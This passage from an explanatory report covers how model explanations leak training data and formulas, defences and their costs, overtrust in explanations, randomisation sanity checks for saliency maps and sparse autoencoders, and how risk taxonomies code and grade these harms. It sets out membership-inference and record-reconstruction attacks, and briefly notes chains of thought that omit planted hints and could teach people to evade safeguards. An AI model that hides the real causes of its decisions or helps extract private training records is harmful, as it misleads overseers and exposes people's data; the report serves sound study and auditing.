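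The researchers found much larger leaks in explanations that consist of training examples. One method shows users the training records that most influenced a decision. A record often strongly influences the model's decision about itself, so an attacker can submit a person's record and check whether the explanation includes it. When the method showed five records, this attack exposed 21% of the training set for census data, 24% for pictures of dogs and fish, and 63% for diabetic patients. The researchers also tried choosing queries so that records already found would have no influence. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish pictures, but only 4% to 5% of the records in the other two sets.

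Unusual records were often more exposed. When explanations showed only the most influential record, the attack revealed the records of 33% of all patients but 61% of those under ten. The 61% figure is uncertain because these children made up only 0.2% of the data, or about four in a training set of 2,000. The census data also showed lower rates for some minorities. But if the pattern holds, explanations meant to protect minorities from discrimination will expose their data more than other people's.

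### Which explanations leak most

Müssener and colleagues chose seven explanation methods whose output contains at least one unaltered value from the training data, and designed attacks on them. They tested 126 combinations of attack, data and model, using three kinds of model and three versions each of heart disease and census records. Half the records in the membership tests had been in the training data.

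| Method | What the user sees | Finding out membership | Recovering whole records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar training records | 100% accurate | Possible, because it shows the records |
| SHAP with a dependence plot | Attributions, and a plot with a point for each training record | Highly accurate in every test | No attack found |
| DiCE | Similar training records with the opposite decision | Above 60% in every test | Worked in every test, but missed some records |
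| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) | For each training record, how the output changes with each feature | Very accurate except with decision trees | Worked well with neural networks, poorly with random forests, never with decision trees |
| Partial dependence | Average output at each training value | Clearly better than guessing on two of six datasets | No attack found |

The other two methods, accumulated local effects and prototypes, are open to the same attacks as partial dependence and nearest neighbours, and the team didn't test them separately. The abstract also mentions LIME, but the experiments don't include it.

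ICE curves can reveal a person's complete record even when they are published without a name. Suppose the refused applicant was in the training data and the bank publishes her curves anonymously. Each curve varies one detail and holds the others fixed. Her score is 0.5 × income − 26 on the first curve, 10 − 0.8 × debt on the second, and 4 or −6 on the third, depending on group. Her real score must appear on all three, so if 4 is missing from either of the first two, her score must be −6. The attacker can then read off an income of 40, a debt of 20 and membership of the group. This works only if the attacker knows which curves belong to the same person and the model gives sufficiently varied scores. It failed on the decision trees in the experiment because they gave only 0 or 1.

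All but one of the membership attacks need only a single use of the explanation method, and all but one need no access to the model's predictions. The SHAP attack, however, also requires a plot of the whole training set, which the attacker searches for an exact match to a person's attributions. A bank that sends applicants only their own attributions does not disclose this plot.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, attacked individual explanations without such a plot, using 15 methods on three image collections. They measured the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly accuses only 0.1% of non-members. This is more useful than accuracy on an evenly divided test, because in practice non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members. An attack that is 60% accurate on both groups finds 600 members but accuses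 40,000 non-members, so fewer than 2% of its accusations are correct. With LIME's default settings on one image collection, the share of members found was 10.26%, which here would mean about 103 members found and 100 non-members wrongly accused.

This contradicts the earlier impression that LIME is safe. However, when Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack on members and non-members from the same source, it found at most 0.52% of members with any of seven methods. The much higher results came when they took the non-members from a different source, so the attack may partly be detecting differences between kinds of image rather than membership.

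### What defences cost

One defence is to make explanations less exact. *DeepLeak* limits extreme values, sets small ones to zero and adds random noise. If the bank capped the refused applicant's attributions at 6 in either direction and set any smaller than 4.5 to zero, −5, −4 and −7 would become −5, 0 and −6. Noise might turn these into −4.3, −0.4 and −5.8. The attributions would no longer add up to −16, and she would learn almost nothing about the effect of her debt, which lowered her score by 4 points.

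For methods with adjustable settings, the team searched for settings that leak less. LIME and SHAP leak less when they divide an image into fewer, larger patches, but the user gets less detail. The alternative in the table below, differentially private training, adds noise while the model learns so that no single record affects it much. The figures show the percentage of members found in tests on a collection of small photographs, where guessing would find 0.1%.

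| Method | Default | Altered explanations or settings | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.38 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 5.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 10.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.88 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 45.44 | 14.16 | 41.79 |

Private training reduced the model's performance by 10% on these photographs and by 2.5% to 8% on the other collections. Altering the explanations does not change the model, and Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. But they measure usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A bank that sent every applicant the same three numbers would score perfectly on this measure and leak nothing, even though its explanations would be useless. Their defences also have no mathematical guarantee, so a better attack might still succeed.

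A defence against one leak may not protect against another. SmoothGrad resisted the membership attack by Shokri and colleagues, but Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad revealed the model practically as fast as plain gradients did.

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries, such as copying a large network from its outputs. They do little to protect the loan formula, which an attacker can recover from one gradient, or to stop the membership attacks that need only one explanation. They also hinder auditors, who need many queries to test pairs of applications. For methods that show examples, a company can replace real people with invented ones. DiCE can generate invented examples, but users usually choose real records to make sure the examples are realistic.

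### Transparency against confidentiality

Milli and colleagues accept commercial value, the risk that people will game the model, and possible leaks of training data as reasons for keeping a model secret. The bank could cite all three for hiding its formula, but hiding the formula would also hide the −10. An applicant who reconstructs the formula exposes the bank's secret but also gets the evidence she needs to contest her refusal. Before coding such a case under 2.1, a coder should ask whether the bank was entitled to the secret.

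The case for confidentiality is stronger for training records than for model details, because the people in those records didn't choose the explanation method and gain nothing when a stranger reads their data. Shokri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider the copying of a model's behaviour unavoidable as long as people can use the model, but the exposure of its training data an unwanted side effect. They leave open whether explanation and privacy must always conflict, though they think methods that protect privacy will probably explain less well.

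Developers of reasoning models face this conflict when they decide whether to show users the raw chain of thought, a summary or only the answer. A competitor could use large amounts of raw reasoning to train its own model. The text may also repeat private details from a user's documents, or show people trying to get around a safeguard how the model decides what to refuse. Publishing it would also create the motive, described by Korbak and colleagues, to make the text look good.

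The main objection to hiding the reasoning is that it also hides evidence. In Young's keyword count, acknowledgments of planted hints appeared far less often in final answers than in chains of thought, so people who see only the answers miss most of them. A summary may restore some, but readers can't tell what it leaves out without seeing the original. The commercial argument is also weaker for a single case than for bulk access. One gradient is enough to copy the loan formula, but one chain of thought reveals very little about a language model's weights, so fear of copying is a poor reason to deny an applicant the reasoning about her own loan.

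Giving different people different information would resolve some of the conflict. The bank could tell the applicant that she needs 7.5 thousand less debt and show the full formula only to a regulator who is bound to secrecy. This would protect the model and the bank's other customers, but the applicant would have to rely on the regulator to notice the −10.

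## Too much trust in explanations

People trust an explanation too much when they believe more than it supports. For example, a regulator who sees a correct explanation of the bank's formula can still reach the wrong conclusion about the formula. An honest bank can make the same mistake about its own formula, even with no attacker involved.

Sometimes the method is at fault. Suppose the compliance officer uses a program that ranks features by the size of the applicant's figures. For the refused applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and a group value of 1, it puts income first and group last, and it would do so whatever weights the bank had chosen. An officer who already believed that income matters most would take this as confirmation, although the ranking contains no information about the formula. (A chain of thought that omits the deciding factor can mislead its readers in much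 the same way.)

In other cases the method is sound, but the reader reads too much into its output. If every applicant at a branch belongs to the protected group, SHAP correctly gives group membership an attribution of 0, but the officer would be wrong to conclude that the formula ignores the group. A different program would fix the useless ranking but wouldn't prevent this mistake.

### Testing a method with random weights

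It is hard to check a heat map directly because nobody knows what the correct map for a neural network looks like. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found an indirect way, which Gipiškis and colleagues include in their catalogue as the randomisation test. It has four steps:

1. Compute the heat map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
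3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

By the end the network has lost everything it learned, so if a map has barely changed, an engineer can't use it to find faults in the model.

In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. A method that explains how images relate to their labels should give different maps for this network and the one trained on the correct labels. For example, if an explanation stayed the same after diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, it did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

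Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on a large photograph classifier, randomising its weights in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the features in the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Passed |
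| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, or by gradients collected over scaled versions of the image | Looked similar after randomisation, but the signs changed |

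A linear model with five pixels shows how the mixed result in the last row can arise. Its gradient is simply its weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Brightness × trained weight | 0 | 0 | 9 | −16 | 0 |
| Random weight | −3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness × random weight | 0 | 0 | −18 | 8 | 0 |

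The gradient map changes at every pixel. The multiplied map highlights pixels 3 and 4 both times, because the other pixels are black and multiplying by their value of 0 gives 0. The numbers at those two pixels change in sign and size, but a person looking for the bright object will still find its shape in both maps. In the photograph classifier, the shape of a bird remained visible in such maps after several stages of randomisation.

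The maps from guided backpropagation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in people who read such outlines as explanations.

### Later disputes about the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of these checks depends on the images. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the bird is both what the network should use and where many of the edges are, so a map of the edges and a map of the evidence can look alike. Its experiments therefore used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, highlighting the right object and producing maps that differed visibly from those of a random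 network.

This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it doesn't help doctors much, because they work with ordinary scans and don't know in advance which part of the image the network uses.

Another follow-up supports the original division between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave gradients unmodified, including a variant of SHAP, responded to random weights. Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier design that produces its own heat maps, and reported that the maps changed considerably.

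### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since run similar tests on the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability. This small network represents the activity in one layer of a language model as a sum of a few components, chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each component stands for one concept, such as debt. There are too many components to examine by hand, so a language model describes each one, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts which words activate the component.

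Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on ordinary language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, though the gap was larger in the smallest models. The scores did fall nearly to the level of guessing, as they should, when the team replaced the representation of each word with fresh noise.

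The components differed more than their scores did. In the random copies, components in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A description such as "responds to the word *debt*" can be correct and score highly even if the network has learned nothing about debt. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be describing a random network accurately, since such a network still passes on the structure of its input. If so, the tool works, and the mistake is to treat a high average score as proof that it has found something the model learned.

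Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the explaining tool instead of the model. They first gave four autoencoder designs artificial data made from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, every design reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered just 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour could therefore miss it even when the tool's overall score looks good.

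The team then fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, trained the rest on the activity of real language models, and compared the result with fully trained versions.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the components | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between components and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
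| Precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These versions were only partly random. In one, the directions that represent the components could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. Trained autoencoders may therefore still find something real, but the results show that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

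### How people use a correct explanation

A randomisation test can't detect mistakes people make when they use a sound method. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied such mistakes in four online experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula like the bank's. Some participants saw a version with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others saw one with eight. Half of these participants saw the formula's weights, while the rest saw only its predictions. The versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

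People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Participants trusted the model too little on ordinary apartments, where they would on average have done better to adopt its price than to adjust it.

The last apartment in the test was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, making it far too high. The weights explained the prediction completely and accurately, including the reason for the error, yet participants who could see them corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't. This difference appeared in the first experiment, with 998 people, and again in the second, with 598 people and lower prices.

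Two further experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of the visible formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the first experiment, people with the simple visible formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the complex hidden one, but the second experiment did not confirm this. The evidence of too much trust therefore comes more from participants' behavior than from their reported confidence.

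These were members of the public with little at stake. A loan officer would know more about lending but might also be in more of a hurry.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They ran user studies on three datasets with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. The system's advice improved participants' results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

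Both findings can be true. Suppose, for example, that a clerk decides 100 loan applications with advice that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 76 + 10 = 86 |
| With explanations | 79 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 79 + 7 = 86 |

The clerk is equally accurate in both rows, and more accurate than the system's advice alone. But with explanations, she accepts three more of the system's mistakes and makes three fewer of her own. A bank that measured only her accuracy would see no change. If the system's mistakes all affect one group, that group is worse off when she sees explanations.

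Expertise may not offer much protection against misleading explanations. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) constructed explanations that closely matched a model's outputs but did not reflect its biases. Their study with domain experts showed that such explanations could lead the experts to trust a problematic model. This seems to be the study of misleading rules that Baniecki and Biecek summarise. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, but a method that simply looks for rules that closely match a model's outputs could produce similar ones by accident. In either case, the danger is that readers take agreement with the model's outputs as evidence of why it produced them.

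### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Researchers distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept all advice reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. The aim is appropriate reliance, which is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested whether explanations improve people's reliance on AI advice in a randomised experiment. Some participants received only the advice, while others also received attributions, similar examples, or both. The study found no evidence that any of these explanations improved reliance of any kind, and it cites four earlier works with similar results.

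Some evidence favors explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how to measure trust and reliance, lists a work titled *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier research cited in the paper on the 2024 experiment found that people were more likely to engage with explanations that were easy to understand, and then used them to verify the AI's decisions. According to that paper, however, this research considered only over-reliance and didn't measure what people would have decided without the AI. The explanations could therefore have made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

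The studies may disagree because some explanations are easier to check than others. If a program recommends refusing an applicant because her debt is 200, but her file lists 20, a clerk can find the error in seconds. The clerk can't check eight weights or a heat map with thousands of pixels so quickly, and may treat their presence as a sign that somebody has already checked. This would fit the apartment experiments, where showing the eight-feature formula led to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments. But it is a hypothesis, and a direct test would have to vary the effort of checking while keeping the task and the advice the same.

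### The excluded record

The catalogue's entry on misunderstanding or overestimating interpretability techniques describes this risk, but PromptRiskDB lists the entry as excluded from the MIT repository's coding. In the version of the repository that Slattery and colleagues describe in 2026, 219 of the 1,725 extracted risks have no domain code. Nobody has published a reason for this exclusion, so any justification for it is speculative.

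The best justification for excluding the entry is that it concerns a tool for evaluating AI, not the effect of an AI system. When choosing documents for the repository, Slattery and colleagues rejected those that focus on how organisations assess risks, because they wanted classifications of the risks themselves. A coder could reasonably apply the same reasoning to a single entry. The entry's wording also supports exclusion. It covers a false sense of security and an overestimate of what the techniques can do, but not what happens afterwards, and coders must keep to the wording.

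However, the entry seems to fit the repository's definition of risk, which includes unfortunate occurrences in AI development. Evaluating models is part of development, and a false sense of security about a model is unfortunate. The coders also included comparable entries on attacks on explanations and on biases that explanations fail to reflect. Both topics concern the same evaluation tools, and both have domain codes. A rule that excludes errors of evaluation would also have to exclude at least part of those entries.

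The other known exclusions don't help to justify this one. PromptRiskDB also marks as excluded a passage headed "Ethical and social risks", which states that deploying AI brings additional threats and that several will be outlined. Like the heading of the catalogue's chapter on evaluations, this passage only introduces other risks, whereas the interpretability entry describes a specific mistake and who makes it.

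Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", fits this risk best. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition covers users who trust or rely on AI systems in ways that lead to "inappropriate relationships with or expectations of AI systems", and it mentions harm from inappropriate use in critical situations. The subdomain applies even though the user in the catalogue's entry trusts the explanation technique, which may not be an AI system (LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model), because people seldom want an explanation for its own sake. A clerk who trusts a heat map too much will also expect too much of the network it describes, and she relies on that network when she approves a payslip.

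The entry could also fit 7.4, lack of transparency or interpretability, whose definition includes the inability to identify and correct errors. That label is better when the explanation method is unreliable, because the reader then has no true account of the model to misread. The entry covers both misreading and unreliable methods, but most of its wording concerns what users believe, so 5.1 is the better single label. The causal codes would be Human and Unintentional, with "Other" for timing because the entry doesn't specify when the mistake occurs.

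### An auditor who approves an unsafe model

Suppose a developer trains a network to find tumours in chest scans. Most of the training scans with tumours came from one clinic, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner, and the network has learned to detect the mark. An auditor examines heat maps for 50 scans and approves the model because the maps outline the lungs, which seems sensible to her. The model then misses tumours at a hospital whose machine prints no mark.

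The missed tumours belong in 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, because the model fails under conditions that differ from those it was trained under. But a coder who records only 7.3 leaves out the audit, which could have prevented the harm. The comparison with the thermometer also does not hold here, because the auditor's approval put the model into use and so her mistake contributed to the harm.

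The right code for her mistake depends on whether a competent person with the same heat maps would have noticed the problem. If the maps came from a method that outlines the lungs whatever the network has learned, a careful reader could not have found the problem from them, and 7.4 applies. If the maps also highlighted the corner and she dismissed this as noise, the information was there and 5.1 fits better. An investigator can check whether the problem was noticeable by showing the maps to other auditors, without guessing what she was thinking.

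The auditor can count as a user under 5.1 because she runs the model and forms expectations of it, and the definition doesn't limit users to customers, though a strict coder might still disagree. If the audit rules required only a look at some heat maps, the coder should add a record under 6.5, governance failure, since another auditor would probably have approved the model too. The auditor's mistake is coded as Human, Unintentional and Pre-deployment, even though it harms patients only after deployment.

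This case differs from a missing explanation because the heat maps may have left the auditor worse off than she would have been without them. Without them, she might have asked for scans from another hospital, on which the model would have failed. She could also have run the same 50 scans through a copy of the network with random weights. If those heat maps had also shown the outline of the lungs, she would have known that the outline was not evidence of what the model had learned.

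## How evaluators compare, apply and grade the categories

Under MIT's definitions, the auditor's mistake in approving the tumour detector could belong in 5.1, 7.4 or 6.5. Another framework might have only one suitable category for it, or none. Slattery and colleagues found that none of the 65 documents behind their preprint covers all 24 subdomains. The broadest covers 19, and the average is 8. Discrimination (1.1) appears in 63% of the documents and leaks of sensitive information (2.1) in 59%, but lack of transparency (7.4) appears in 33% and overreliance (5.1) in 32%. Shared vocabulary doesn't prove agreement, since Slattery and colleagues warn in the journal version that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one.

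### Where six frameworks put the same harms

Five other frameworks are worth comparing with MIT's: IBM's AI Risk Atlas, NIST's Generative AI Profile, AIR 2024, AILuminate and the Eticas taxonomy. The NIST profile (2024) lists twelve risk areas. AIR 2024 contains 314 types of risk, drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot's responses are acceptable. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes version 3.0.0 of the taxonomy from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems.

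In the table, "none named" means no main category's name fits the harm. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear whether the framework's detailed entries mention the harm.

| Framework | Opacity | Misuse of interpretability | Attacks on explanations | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Unexplainable output; lack of model transparency | Unconfirmed; closest is evasion attack | Unconfirmed; closest is evasion attack | Membership inference attack; revealing confidential information |
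| NIST Generative AI Profile | None named | None named; closest is information security | None named; closest is information security | Data privacy |
| AIR 2024 | Has a close match, according to Eticas | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Clause on personal data |
| AILuminate | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Unconfirmed |
| Eticas | Transparency and Explainability | Security and Misuse | Unconfirmed; closest is Security and Misuse | Privacy and Confidentiality |

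The frameworks agree most about information leaks. Their categories for leaks generally don't depend on how the information got out, so they cover a patient's record that appears in an explanation, even if they were written without explanations in mind. Most of the frameworks also have a category for opacity. AILuminate is an exception because it grades the content of responses, such as whether they would help someone commit a violent crime. A chatbot that refused a loan without giving reasons would not violate that standard.

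Only the MIT repository clearly covers attacks on explanations, in records it took from Gipiškis and colleagues. IBM defines an evasion attack as a slight change to the input that makes a model produce incorrect results. This definition excludes an attack that changes only the explanation's heat map, because the model's result stays correct.

Most of the opacity categories describe missing explanations. Eticas defines its category as the risk that systems operate "without adequate explanation". An auditor could count a false explanation as inadequate, but the definition doesn't require her to check for one. IBM does mention wrong explanations, warning that they may lead people to trust a model too much. The frameworks cover excessive trust in general under other categories: over- or under-reliance in IBM, human-AI configuration in NIST, and Autonomy and Agency in Eticas, which Eticas has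 not yet published.

### What a match between categories means

Anyone who works with several frameworks needs to know which of their categories correspond. IBM maintains AI Atlas Nexus, an open-source tool that links the company's own atlas to the MIT repository, NIST's profile, AILuminate and other lists. The tool held 556 risks in November 2025. The links use five relations from SKOS, a web standard for connecting lists of concepts.

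| Match | Meaning | Example in AI Atlas Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The categories are interchangeable | IBM's impact on the environment and NIST's environmental impacts |
| Close | They are interchangeable for some purposes | IBM's toxic output and NIST's dangerous, violent or hateful content |
| Broad | The other category is wider | IBM's evasion attack to NIST's information security |
| Narrow | The other category is narrower | NIST's dangerous, violent or hateful content to IBM's harmful code generation |
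| Related | There is some connection | IBM's evasion attack to MIT's 2.2 |

In SKOS, software can follow a chain of exact matches from one list to the next. It can't do this with close matches, because small differences add up until the last category in a chain may have little in common with the first. Related matches can be very loose. For example, IBM's tool relates MIT's subdomain on toxic content to AILuminate's hazard on intellectual property, and AILuminate's hazard on violent crimes to a security risk called sensitive information disclosure. A company that counted every related match as coverage would greatly overestimate what it had tested.

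Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the same relations to map Eticas's taxonomy to 18 frameworks, and their summary table gives each category's best match in each framework. Transparency and Explainability has a close or exact match in 12 of the 18, the same number as bias or privacy. The table may overstate how widely the frameworks agree, because a single subcategory with a close match is enough to fill a cell. A category with seven subcategories would get the same cell whether one or all of them matched.

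A framework may cover a subject even if its cell in the table is empty. The table shows no match between Eticas's transparency category and China's TC260 framework, although the 2024 version of that framework listed poor explainability among its risks. Eticas maps the 2025 version, whose wording may differ, and records a match only where it sees a clear equivalent. The governance cell for MIT is also empty, although MIT has a subdomain called "Governance failure". This is defensible despite the similar names, because MIT's definition concerns regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, while Eticas's concerns an organisation's own procedures.

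Galdon Clavell and colleagues call leakage of personal data an exact match for MIT's 2.1, but a broad match would have been more accurate, because 2.1 also covers inferring private information and losing confidential intellectual property. Eticas has since widened its category to include confidential and proprietary data, which brings the two closer.

The team also claims that one mapped risk supplies evidence for seven frameworks "at the conceptual level". One of the seven is the EU's AI Act, whose matching provision concerns attacks on confidentiality, but a test for leaks doesn't establish whether anyone complied with the law, whatever its result. Some frameworks also list different kinds of things. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the impact of its AI systems, and a bank could do that conscientiously and still use a discriminatory formula. For this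 reason Eticas avoids exact matches between harms and procedures.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues looked for gaps in their Eticas taxonomy by mapping NIST's twelve areas back to it, because a mapping that starts from Eticas's own categories can't reveal one that is missing. They found that it covered seven areas directly and four partially, and did not cover intellectual property. The check is sensible, but none of NIST's twelve areas is about explanations, so even full coverage would not have shown whether Eticas covers the harms that explanations cause.

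### From a category to a grade

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most taxonomies name risks without providing a way to grade them. A bank could use one to classify its explanations under "Transparency and Explainability" and still not know whether they are any good. Their grading method starts with a mechanism, which is one of the ways a risk can occur. A probe is a procedure that tries to trigger the mechanism, and a metric turns the results into a number. Fixed bands convert that number into a severity from 0 to 5. The highest severity in any test determines the grade, from A to E.

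The worked example is the leakage of personal data through a mechanism in which someone gives a language model an email address and the model later reveals it to another person. The metric is the share of trials in which the address appears in the output. The three probes differ in how many demonstrations the model receives of an assistant revealing such data.

| Probe | Disclosure rate | Severity |
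|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 0% | 1 |
| One demonstration | 51% | 4 |
| Three demonstrations | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. Because two of the three tests reached a severity of at least 3, the result also carries the label "systemic", to distinguish it from a failure in a single test. The average disclosure rate is 45%, below the 60% at which severity 5 begins, so grading by the average would have hidden the worst result. It would also have hidden the difference between a model that resists a plain request and one that complies after a single demonstration.

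Eticas calculates rates separately for each type of data for the same reason. Suppose a model reveals email addresses in 90% of trials and telephone numbers in 14%, with the same number of trials for each. The combined rate of 52% has a severity of 4, but the 90% rate for email addresses has a severity of 5.

The severity bands depend on how the model leaks the data. If a model reveals personal data that it memorised during training, severity 5 begins at 30% instead of 60%. Eticas sets the lower threshold because people whose data were in the training set usually don't know that they are exposed, whereas people who type an address into a chatbot have some idea that they are exposing it. Eticas also allows a higher severity in regulated settings, where a single leak may be serious whatever the rate.

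These figures illustrate the method and have little to do with today's models, because they come from published DecodingTrust benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Eticas applied its bands to those results, so the example shows that the method can turn a number into a grade, but not that two auditors testing the same system would get the same number. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the bands as a first calibration and the benchmark as a substitute for a live audit.

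Eticas sells audits, as the paper discloses, and keeps most of its calibration private. It has published 32 of its 70 active subcategories, but all the probes and thresholds for only this one risk. Another auditor could use the same names for the risk and the mechanism but set different severity bands. If that auditor's severity 5 began at 90%, a disclosure rate of 84% would get a severity of 4 and a better grade. A customer who saw only the two letter grades could not tell whether the systems differed or the auditors had just used different bands. Publishing the thresholds would solve this, but it would also give away part of what Eticas sells.

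### The same steps for unreliable explanations

Eticas has defined its method for five of its top-level categories, but not for Transparency and Explainability. The following sketch shows what a test for that category might involve. It uses invented results from the loan example, and no one, including Eticas, has adopted it.

| Mechanism | Probe | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method ignores the model | Replace the formula's weights with arbitrary ones | Share of attributions that stay the same | 0 of 3 |
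| The written reasoning omits the cause | Add the branch manager's opinion to each file | Share of changed decisions whose reasoning doesn't mention him | 75% |
| The owner hides a feature | Submit pairs that differ only in group membership | Difference between the effect in the pair and the attribution | 10 points |

All three metrics are easy to calculate, but there is no agreed way to convert them into severity ratings. For the refused applicant, all three attributions changed when the weights changed, which looks like a clear pass. Heat maps with thousands of pixels would usually give a result between a clear pass and a clear failure, and nobody has established how much similarity is harmless.

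Eticas needs different severity bands for two kinds of leak, so there is no reason to expect either set to suit omissions from written reasoning. If the auditor used the leak bands anyway, an omission rate of 75% would have a severity of 5. The rate also depends on the classifier. With Young's two classifiers, the measured omission rate of Qwen3.5-27B is 31.7% and 1.1%, so if severity 5 began at 30%, the choice of classifier could decide whether the model got the worst grade.

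The pairs of applications raise a different difficulty, because no threshold can separate false explanations from correct ones unless the auditor also fixes the comparison group. Group membership takes 10 points from the refused applicant, but the bank's false explanation gives it an attribution of 0, a difference of 10. The correct SHAP attribution of −7 still leaves a difference of 3, so a threshold of zero would reject correct explanations. At a branch where every applicant belongs to the group, the correct attribution is 0 and the difference is 10, the same as for the false explanation.

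Because the highest severity sets the grade, one badly chosen threshold could decide the whole result. It would be better to base the thresholds on consequences. Researchers could give auditors explanations with known omissions and record how often the auditors approve a discriminatory model. If approvals rose sharply once explanations left out the deciding factor in more than, for example, one case in ten, that rate would be a reasonable place to start a severe band.

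### How consistently coders apply the categories

Grades are comparable only if evaluators assign the same problem to the same category. In the original MIT AI Risk Repository, one person coded each record. According to the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), since version 2 one person has both extracted and coded the risks in each new document, referring unclear cases to the core research team.

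The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues probably entered the repository under this later rule, since it is not among the 13 documents added by December 2024 but the March 2025 version of the preprint quotes its definition of risk. If so, one person probably coded all six entries on interpretability. Differences between coders would then be an unlikely explanation for the uneven timing codes and the decision to exclude one entry while including similar ones.

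The preprint reports two rates of agreement, both on which documents to include. Two team members made the same decision on 21 of 23 articles (91%) in a trial, and on all of the full texts that both of them read. Neither rate measures how consistently people code risks, and that agreement can't be calculated when only one person codes each record.

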